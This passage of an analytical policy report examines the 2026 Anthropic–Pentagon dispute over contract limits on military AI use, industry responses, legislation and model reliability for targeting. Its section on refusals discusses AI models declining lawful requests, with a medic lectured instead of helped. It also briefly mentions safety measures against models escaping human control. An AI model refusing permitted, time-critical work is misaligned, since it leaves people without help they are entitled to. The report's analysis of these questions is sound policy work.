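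Companies include such warnings to protect themselves, since investors may sue over a risk they left out. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) notes that they are routine, particularly for government contractors. The warnings are therefore weak evidence of how much business Anthropic has lost, but better evidence that its leaders and lawyers treat political hostility as a continuing risk. Bonifacic (2026) considered that worry justified in *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better*, written shortly before the midterm elections.

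The dispute has evidently not crippled Anthropic, which had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz. The $200 million ceiling on its Pentagon award is a little over 1 percent of that. Its indirect sales were worth much more. In March, Axios quoted insiders who expected a lasting blacklisting to cost the company tens of billions of dollars in direct and indirect contracts over the coming years.

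As a listed company, Anthropic must now report regularly to investors and risks lawsuits if it misleads them. These obligations could force it to disclose a large change in its government business. But it is unlikely to disclose the terms of a new Pentagon contract, because the contract may be too small to matter to investors and securities rules let companies omit classified information.

### The working group

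When OpenAI revised its agreement on March 2, it also announced that the Pentagon planned to set up a working group. The members would be leaders from the frontier labs and cloud providers, and the department's own policy and operational staff. OpenAI said it would take part and expected the group to be an "important forum" for discussing new AI capabilities, privacy and national security. It gave no date for a first meeting.

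As OpenAI described it, the group would discuss issues but not approve anything. It could still be useful. If several labs found, for example, that their models were misidentifying vehicles in satellite images, they could warn the Pentagon together, so that no single company would look difficult. However, the group OpenAI described would include only people who sell the models or use them, and nobody from Congress, the courts or civil liberties organisations.

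The idea also fitted OpenAI's wish for all labs to have the same terms. It had asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every lab and to try to settle with Anthropic, and it told the government that Anthropic should not be labeled a supply chain risk. This was generous to a rival, but it also suited OpenAI, because if every lab accepted the same limits, the Pentagon could not replace OpenAI with a company that had none.

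### Lobbying and political spending

Anthropic told investors that it had backed political groups and spoken out on AI policy, and that it expected to keep doing so even though this might provoke retaliation. In September, Trump mocked Amodei on Truth Social as a "perfect little angel". Fortune (2026) reported that in June the company sent senior technical staff to Washington over a weekend to lobby against the export restrictions. Anthropic has also drafted an AI bill, which leaked in October.

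Lobbying makes sense for a company with Anthropic's two limits, because a law would bind the Pentagon whichever model it used. A contract clause applies only while the Pentagon uses Claude, and it has almost stopped. A law would also put Anthropic's competitors under the same restrictions, so the company has both a principled and a commercial reason to want one.

Other companies' lobbying is more clearly connected to sales. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the large technology companies were pitching ideas to keep receiving federal contracts, while lawmakers criticised the administration's approach to AI as "ad-hoc".

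### Did scrutiny harden the limits?

Employees, customers, advocacy groups and members of Congress, mostly Democrats, have asked these companies for stricter limits on military work, while the Pentagon and the White House have asked for fewer limits. Any account of how this scrutiny has affected the companies has to distinguish between the two kinds of pressure.

Anthropic is the obvious example of a company that did not give in. On February 27, it wrote that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position on mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. It then sued and gave up its classified work. In October it tightened its public rules on weapons and surveillance, and in early December it still had not signed the Pentagon's terms.

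Anthropic kept its two limits on military use but did not make its position stricter. Both limits had been in its Pentagon terms from the start, and it agreed to drop most of its other limits during the talks. The stricter October rules apply to ordinary customers, and Anthropic did not link them to the dispute.

Shoker argues that the two limits Anthropic demanded essentially matched existing US law and policy, including the requirement in Directive 3000.09 for appropriate human judgment. She thinks the Pentagon forced a confrontation partly as a show of strength, because giving in would have set a precedent for later negotiations. She is probably right about the precedent, but she understates how far the limits went beyond existing rules. The directive allows some fully autonomous weapons, and the law allows agencies to buy data about Americans without a warrant. Anthropic offered the National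 Security Agency access in exchange for a promise about bought data, which it is unlikely to have done if existing rules already covered that data.

OpenAI is a better example of a company adding a limit under pressure. In March, it added sentences on bought data after a weekend of protest by staff and customers. In July, it published principles that apply to all its national security customers, a few months after Democratic senators asked it and other companies about their safeguards. The senators may have influenced that decision, but the timing alone doesn't prove it, and OpenAI was also expanding its government business and needed general rules.

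### Did government pressure loosen them?

Hegseth's January memorandum has had the clearest effect on contract terms. It made "any lawful use" the standard for every AI contract and, according to AEI, a conservative think tank, formally opened the renegotiation with Anthropic. Within four months, xAI, OpenAI and Google had all accepted similar language for classified work. Google also reportedly agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, which it seems very unlikely to have offered unasked.

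The strongest evidence that Pentagon pressure changed a company's decisions comes from Anthropic. The court record shows that the company abandoned most of its restrictions while the Pentagon was demanding that it abandon all of them, though it refused in the end to give up the rest. No other explanation fits the timing as well.

The timing offers less evidence that political pressure changed the rest of the industry, because OpenAI, Meta and Google had all loosened their public rules on military work before Hegseth asked for anything. OpenAI and Meta did so under President Biden. Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk also came too late to explain OpenAI's deal, though the earlier threat against Anthropic may have hurried it. Mowshowitz, in *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain Risk*, quotes a news report that the Pentagon and OpenAI had agreed on a framework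 before Anthropic's deadline passed.

Google is the company most likely to have learned from the designation, because it signed its contract two months later. But it had spent the previous year seeking national security work, and may have wanted the contract enough to accept those terms without any threat.

### Did the limits move out of sight?

This account fits OpenAI best. In 2023, OpenAI prohibited military use in rules published on its website. It now restricts the Pentagon's use through a contract, of which it has published a few paragraphs, and through classifiers and other controls on a classified network. OpenAI prefers this arrangement, with some reason, because a classifier can block requests that published rules could only forbid.

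Tucker reported in August that the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures for AI models. Those measures seem to concern models escaping human control more than limits on military use, so they are only indirect evidence of how the companies decide on military work.

Google mostly dropped its limit on weapons work rather than moving it into a contract. It deleted a public promise not to build weapons, and its later contract reportedly contains language on autonomous weapons that Google cannot enforce. Anthropic's two limits on the Pentagon were in a confidential contract from the beginning, and the lawsuit made them far better known. OpenAI published more about its military terms in 2026 than in any earlier year, largely because critics demanded it.

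If the companies now limit military use through software rather than written policies, outsiders need different evidence to judge those limits. They can quickly compare two versions of a usage policy, but to assess a classifier they would need to know which requests it blocks, how often it fails to block one it should, and who can switch it off. None of these companies has published that information for a classified system.

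### Money and competition

The companies would probably have changed some of their rules even without scrutiny, because they wanted to sell to the government and feared losing the work to each other. By the time Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum, a Pentagon official had told Albergotti that Grok's maker had already agreed to classified use and that other frontier labs were close to agreements. A lab that insisted on a limit could therefore expect a rival to replace it. The Pentagon encouraged this competition. Michael wanted several suppliers on identical terms, and by June the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models.

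Competition had earlier worked in Anthropic's favor. Michael said on a podcast in March that the company had become "deeply embedded" in the department because its competitors had been slower to pursue large customers and to send engineers to work alongside them, according to Fortune (2026). While Claude was the only model on classified networks, Anthropic could hold out for terms that the department would not have given a replaceable supplier. The Pentagon's dependence on Claude also alarmed it and led it to find replacements.

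Commercial motives can also favor limits on military work. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) noted that Amodei had won praise and Claude had gained downloads. It also called the threat to Anthropic a "hammer blow" to the trustworthiness of American technology, when many countries were looking for alternatives. A lab that has refused a US government demand may find it easier to sell to foreign customers, such as a German hospital. OpenAI had similar reasons to advertise that its agreement had more guardrails than Anthropic's, since it was losing users and facing angry staff that weekend.

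Anthropic's refusal is harder to explain as a business decision. On February 26, the company knew that Hegseth was threatening to cut it off from the defense industry, and it could not have foreseen that Claude would top the app store two days later. It later estimated that it could lose several billion dollars in 2026 alone. Its leaders may have expected some reward from customers and recruits, but they were taking a large and fairly obvious risk to get it. Google and xAI accepted the Pentagon's standard and kept the business, and money and competition explain most of what they did.

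## Who should set the limits on military use of AI?

Four answers recur in the court briefs, bills and employee letters of 2026. The Trump administration and its allies think officials who are accountable to voters should decide. Anthropic and many of its supporters defend a company's right to refuse uses it thinks are unsafe or wrong. Some members of Congress and advocacy groups want to put the limits into law. Some of the labs' employees think the companies should stay out of military work, or at least out of combat.

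A person can hold more than one of these views. Amodei defends his company's right to refuse, and he also complains that the law has not caught up with AI. The views conflict mainly where the law sets no limits, because until Congress acts, either the Pentagon or the supplier makes the final decision.

### Officials who answer to voters

The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Joel Thayer, a lawyer there, wants "those most accountable to the American people" to set the terms of war. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects when it takes the benefits of working inside military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

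His colleague O'Neill (2026) was blunter in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, saying that Anthropic wanted to be the future of American power "right up until American power asks something of it". Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in a post quoted by Fox News that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company".

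People can accept the argument from accountability and still agree with Anthropic's limits. Voters can remove a president, and a president can dismiss a defense secretary, but neither can dismiss Amodei. People who support his two limits might also oppose those set by another company. For example, a lab whose owner opposed defending Taiwan could forbid the use of its model for that purpose. If suppliers may decide how the military uses their products, the Pentagon would have no better grounds to object to that limit than to Anthropic's.

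Voters cannot punish military uses of AI that they don't know about. The contracts are mostly secret, many of the uses are classified, and Hegseth has not publicly answered most of Congress's questions. Thayer's reply relies partly on judges. He agreed with Judge Lin that the government cannot avoid judicial review just by invoking national security, though he thought she gave too little weight to the military's need for certainty.

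Judges also have trouble finding out what secret programs do. *Brief of Amici Curiae FIRE et al* (2026), from five groups that include the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the libertarian Cato Institute, cites a judge on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. In opinions later made public, he conceded that he had difficulty getting full accounts of surveillance programs and checking whether the government had complied with the rules. Accountability to voters and courts therefore works better for a strike that makes the news than for a database that nobody outside the government knows about.

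Thayer concedes that a company may decline the government's business, which also narrows the dispute to companies that already supply it. O'Neill's institute holds that once a supplier is "materially intertwined" with national security operations, the government may treat the supplier's conditions as a supply chain concern. That complaint would be fair against a company that added a restriction after the military had come to depend on it. But Anthropic's two limits had applied from the start, and the Pentagon built Claude into its systems anyway.

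### The company that makes the model

Anthropic says it is acting as an ordinary seller, not exercising a veto. Its lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the D.C. Circuit that if the model did not meet the government's needs, the government could just not buy it, Bloomberg reported. According to a brief quoted by the Society for the Rule of Law, the company may configure its products "as it sees fit for lawful uses", just as the Pentagon may refuse them.

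Anthropic gave both technical and moral reasons for its limits. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, said in a court declaration that using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare would put troops and civilians at "unacceptable risk", a claim about what the product can do. He also said that mass surveillance could "seriously infringe Americans' rights", a moral objection that would hold even if Claude worked perfectly.

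The claim about fitness is easier to accept from a supplier, because a supplier knows how its product can fail. A ladder maker, for example, states the maximum load its ladders can hold. Jovana Davidovic, who studies military ethics at the University of Iowa, told Small Wars Journal (2026) that developers are responsible for what their AI systems do, and that their decisions matter more as the systems become more autonomous. If she is right, it would be odd to blame a company for how a weapon behaves but give it no say in whether the weapon is ready.

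The moral claim needs more support, and technology trade associations offer one kind in TechNet et al.'s *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026). Since 1994 Congress has told agencies to buy commercial products where practicable, and sellers normally supply them on commercial terms. The associations warn that if a dispute over terms can end in a security designation, their members will "rationally recalculate" whether government work is worth the risk. The associations have an interest in the outcome, since many of their members sell to the Pentagon. Congress also preferred commercial products because they save time and money, which does not imply that it wanted sellers to shape how an army fights.

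FIRE et al. argue instead from free speech. Anthropic expresses its values in the way it trains Claude, they say, so the government cannot force a model to run without safeguards, just as it cannot tell newspapers what to print. This would be a serious objection if Hegseth had used the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic retrain Claude. It fits the contract dispute less well, because the two limits on the Pentagon were promises about use, and Claude Gov had no technical control that enforced them. The Pentagon could therefore have had what it wanted without any change to Claude's output.

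Anthropic had far more outside support in court than the government did. The D.C. Circuit's opinion lists fifteen briefs on Anthropic's side, from groups including retired senior officers, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Not all of them argued that companies should set the limits. In its *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, for example, the Foundation for American Innovation asked the judges to preserve "lawful Pentagon power" and objected mainly that the Pentagon had not made the findings Congress requires. A taxpayers' foundation complained that the government was denying Anthropic the scale to compete with foreign rivals, according to BCLP, the law firm that drafted its brief.

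A seller's freedom to refuse does little harm while the buyer can go elsewhere. The Pentagon could not easily do so in February, when Claude was the only model on its classified networks. TechNet and the other trade associations explain that contractors cannot simply uninstall Claude, because they have used it to write code that is now part of other products, and they often cannot tell which lines it wrote. The associations meant this as an argument against the designation, but it is also a good reason to worry about depending on one supplier.

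Anthropic responds that Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. That would eventually have ended the Pentagon's dependence on the company, but it would not have helped a commander who needed to use the AI in a forbidden way the following week.

### Congress

Supporters of a statute point out that the Pentagon can change its contracts and policies without a vote. OpenAI's surveillance terms changed over a weekend. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, the president's June memorandum revoked some of the Biden administration's restrictions. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote to the armed services committees that if Congress does nothing, it will leave the rules to contractors, technology companies and officials "with no clear law to follow".

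Some sponsors of bills on military AI would set limits that apply however good the technology becomes, whereas Anthropic's limit on weapons could lapse once models become reliable. Office of Senator Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), a summary of her bill, states that some command decisions are "too risky and too consequential for machines to decide", whatever the merits of AI. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who sponsored a House bill with Michigan Republican Tom Barrett, said that no machine should have "the power to decide to kill a human being on its own", according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026).

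A statute would give the other camps much of what they want. Elected legislators would write it, as Thayer's principle requires, and it would apply no matter which company's model the Pentagon used. Companies would also not have to choose between their rules and their customers.

But Congress has known for years that agencies buy Americans' data without warrants, and it has not stopped them. A supporter of Anthropic could fairly ask what a company should do until Congress acts. The sponsors' answer was to attach their proposals to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) urged the same approach in October.

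That route favours wording that both parties can accept, which may be too vague to restrain anyone. Tsotniashvili, another expert interviewed by Small Wars Journal, said that writing Directive 3000.09 into law was necessary but insufficient, because human oversight could be "ceremonial" without more specific rules. Congress might also vote to allow exactly what a company considers wrong. Although a law can settle what the military may do, it does not by itself oblige a particular company to help.

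### No military work, or none in combat

The best-known case for staying out of military work came from the roughly 600 Google employees who signed the April letter. They wanted the company to refuse all classified work, arguing in part that once a model runs on a classified network, its maker may not know how the military uses it and so could not keep any promises about those uses.

Anthropic's experience supports them. Its terms were the strictest in the industry, but it could neither see nor block forbidden uses of Claude, so it was in much the same position as a company with no terms.

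Fourteen scholars who filed a brief as Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026) object to autonomous weapons on moral grounds. Under the Catholic theory of just war, a person must judge whether the force in a particular attack is proportionate to its military goal and whether it spares civilians. The scholars say such judgments take practical wisdom and are "not mere pattern matching". They conclude that an autonomous weapon could never meet the theory's requirements, however accurate it became, and they describe their stance as stricter than Anthropic's.

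The argument depends on what a human has to judge. An artillery officer who fires at a map reference also judges in advance, about people he cannot see. The scholars need to explain why a commander who sends a drone after tanks in an otherwise empty valley has not made the same kind of judgment. Their case is stronger when the weapon will encounter situations its commander could not have foreseen.

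On surveillance, the same scholars appeal to subsidiarity, the Catholic principle that the smallest competent body, closest to the people affected, should make a decision. Mass surveillance does the reverse by letting a remote authority judge people whose lives it does not understand. The scholars do not ask the labs to leave military work altogether, and they say they do not speak for the Church.

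The most serious objection to leaving military work is that armed forces also protect people. If the best labs refused all such work, American troops would have worse tools, while Chinese companies would not similarly refuse to supply China's troops. A company could respond by excluding only combat, as Google tried in 2018 when it ruled out weapons but kept cybersecurity and search and rescue. General-purpose models make that distinction hard to apply. An analyst may use a summary of intercepted messages to warn a base of an attack or to choose whom to bomb. Only someone who can see the analyst's work can tell which.

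Complete refusal avoids that problem at a high price, because the company also gives up work that few of its employees would object to.

### Does existing law cover the feared uses?

Surveillance law covers wiretaps but leaves a gap for data that agencies buy. Neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon seriously disputes this, but they disagree about whether the gap needs closing and who should close it.

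Language models have probably widened it. FIRE et al. cite *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, a February 2026 paper on using models to identify the people behind anonymous accounts. Brokers often sell records without names, and people who post under a pseudonym expect it to give them some privacy. That protection weakens if software can cheaply match the records and posts to real people.

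The groups give the example of a request to search Americans' social media for criticism of the government and identify the anonymous critics. Punishing the critics for their views would violate the First Amendment, but reading their public posts usually requires no warrant, and they might never learn that anyone had identified them.

The law on weapons regulates results more than methods. Attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians and must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage, whether a person or a machine picks the target. But no rule of American law requires a person to approve every strike. War crimes also generally require intent or something close to it, so a malfunction could kill many civilians and leave nobody to prosecute. The Pentagon is right that existing law would apply to autonomous weapons, but Anthropic is also right that its model can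 be unfit for a lawful use.

### Are the models reliable enough for weapons?

The Pentagon has not argued publicly that Claude is ready to kill without supervision, so most of the public evidence on that question comes from Anthropic. Kaplan declared that today's systems, including Claude, are "not capable of reliably carrying out lethal autonomous warfare". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also treated it as undisputed that language models can depart from their developers' intentions or repeat mistaken judgments from their training data, and that the risk grows when they act with little supervision.

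Anthropic's admission that its product is unfit for a customer's purpose is more credible because companies rarely have a commercial reason to say this. But the admission helped Anthropic's lawsuit, and the company didn't publish an error rate with it.

The Pentagon and its cloud providers test new versions of Claude themselves before putting them into use. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of people and with a baseline for models. This method is sensible because what matters is whether the model makes worse mistakes than the person it would replace. But the court's account of these tests gives no scores, and a good score on intelligence summaries would be little evidence of how well the model chooses targets.

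Even a published accuracy figure could mislead, because whether a model is reliable enough depends on where a commander uses it. Suppose a model recognises 99 percent of tanks and mistakes 1 percent of civilian vehicles for tanks. If it surveys 10,000 vehicles near a city, and 100 of them are tanks, it will pick out 99 tanks and 99 civilian vehicles, so half its targets will be wrong. In a desert where 9,000 of the 10,000 vehicles are tanks, the same model would pick out 8,910 tanks and only 10 civilian vehicles.

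Copies of a model also share its faults, so a thousand drones with the same software may all misread the same kind of scene, unlike a tired soldier, whose mistake may be limited to one scene. An enemy who discovers the fault can exploit it with decoys.

The Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists contrast this with Waymo, which has committed to "demonstrably safe AI" for its self-driving cars. A car company can count crashes over millions of miles on roads that change slowly. An army has far fewer chances to test under real conditions, its opponent adapts on purpose, and it may never learn who was inside a building it destroyed. People demand a lot of evidence before they trust software with lives in peacetime, and it would be hard to collect as much in war.

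Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Claude through Maven during the campaign in Iran. The military evidently found the system useful, but the figures officials have given, such as 13,000 targets struck, measure speed and volume and do not show how often the system was wrong.

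At a hearing in Washington on September 16, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). If they are right, reliability matters well beyond autonomous weapons, because an officer who has a few seconds to approve each target adds little protection. ARI raises the same concern when it says that no operator should end up "rubber-stamping" a machine's recommendations. Anthropic's limit would not prevent this, because a person would still approve each target.

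Based on the public evidence, nobody should let a general-purpose model choose human targets by itself. This conclusion applies to the models of 2026, and not to specialised systems that shoot down incoming missiles, which do a much narrower job.

### Do refusals endanger operations?

Contract limits and trained refusals can be dangerous in different ways. A contract limit can make a cautious officer hesitate or lead to a dispute afterwards, but it cannot stop software in the middle of an operation. A model trained to refuse some requests might decline one on the spot. For instance, a medic who asks how to treat nerve gas exposure could get a lecture about chemical weapons when a patient has minutes to live.

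The government's lawyers repeatedly cited Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but nothing in the court record suggests that the agency was unhappy with how Anthropic fixed the problem. Thiyagu Ramasamy of Anthropic testified in writing that, apart from the dispute over usage limits, government customers had given only positive feedback on Claude's performance. His testimony is not independent, but the court cited nothing that contradicts it.

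Michael's larger fear was that Anthropic would switch Claude off. After the company asked about the raid in Venezuela, he wrote of "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would disable its software, according to Bot Mutiny. The technical evidence did not support this fear for models already in use. His worry about future versions is more reasonable, but the Pentagon tests each version before using it and could measure how often it refuses lawful requests. The Pentagon could also keep a second company's model ready. It now has eight suppliers on its classified networks, so one model's refusal should be less dangerous than it was in January.

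Removing refusals is also dangerous because the law requires soldiers to disobey plainly unlawful orders, and a model that almost never refuses would be a weaker check than the people it replaces. A model often has too little information about an operation to judge what is lawful, so a defender of the Pentagon could argue that officers should make that judgment. That argument is less convincing when the request is to profile everyone at a protest, because the problem is clear from the request itself.

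### Does refusing only hand the work to someone else?

When an AI company refuses some military uses of its technology, most of the work usually continues without it. Project Maven carried on without Google, and by September the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic.

It is harder to tell whether the replacements are less careful. Their known limits on weapons are weaker than Anthropic's were, but OpenAI claims to have technical controls that Anthropic never had. The military probably faces fewer contractual restrictions than it did in January, though outsiders cannot compare how the models behave on classified networks.

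Anthropic would have kept little control over military use of its models if it had stayed and accepted "all lawful uses". Its terms would have matched xAI's, and its engineers would have had no more power to stop a strike than OpenAI's do. The argument that a careful company should keep working with the military holds only if the company can still do something in that role that a careless one would not.

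Refusal had effects besides the transfer of work. It disrupted the Pentagon for more than six months, led to a lawsuit that made internal memoranda and emails public, and drew attention to purchased data just before OpenAI added language on that subject to its contract. A quieter refusal, such as declining to bid, might have had none of these effects.

People who want AI companies out of military work can reply that if a company thinks it wrong to help choose whom to kill, a competitor's willingness to do so does not make it right. But one company's departure is unlikely to change much on the battlefield.

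A joint refusal by all the leading labs would do more, and the employees who signed "We Will Not Be Divided" asked for a limited version of it. Even a full joint refusal would not leave the military without AI, because Meta has already released models that anyone can download, and the Pentagon could run those on its own computers without a supplier's cooperation.
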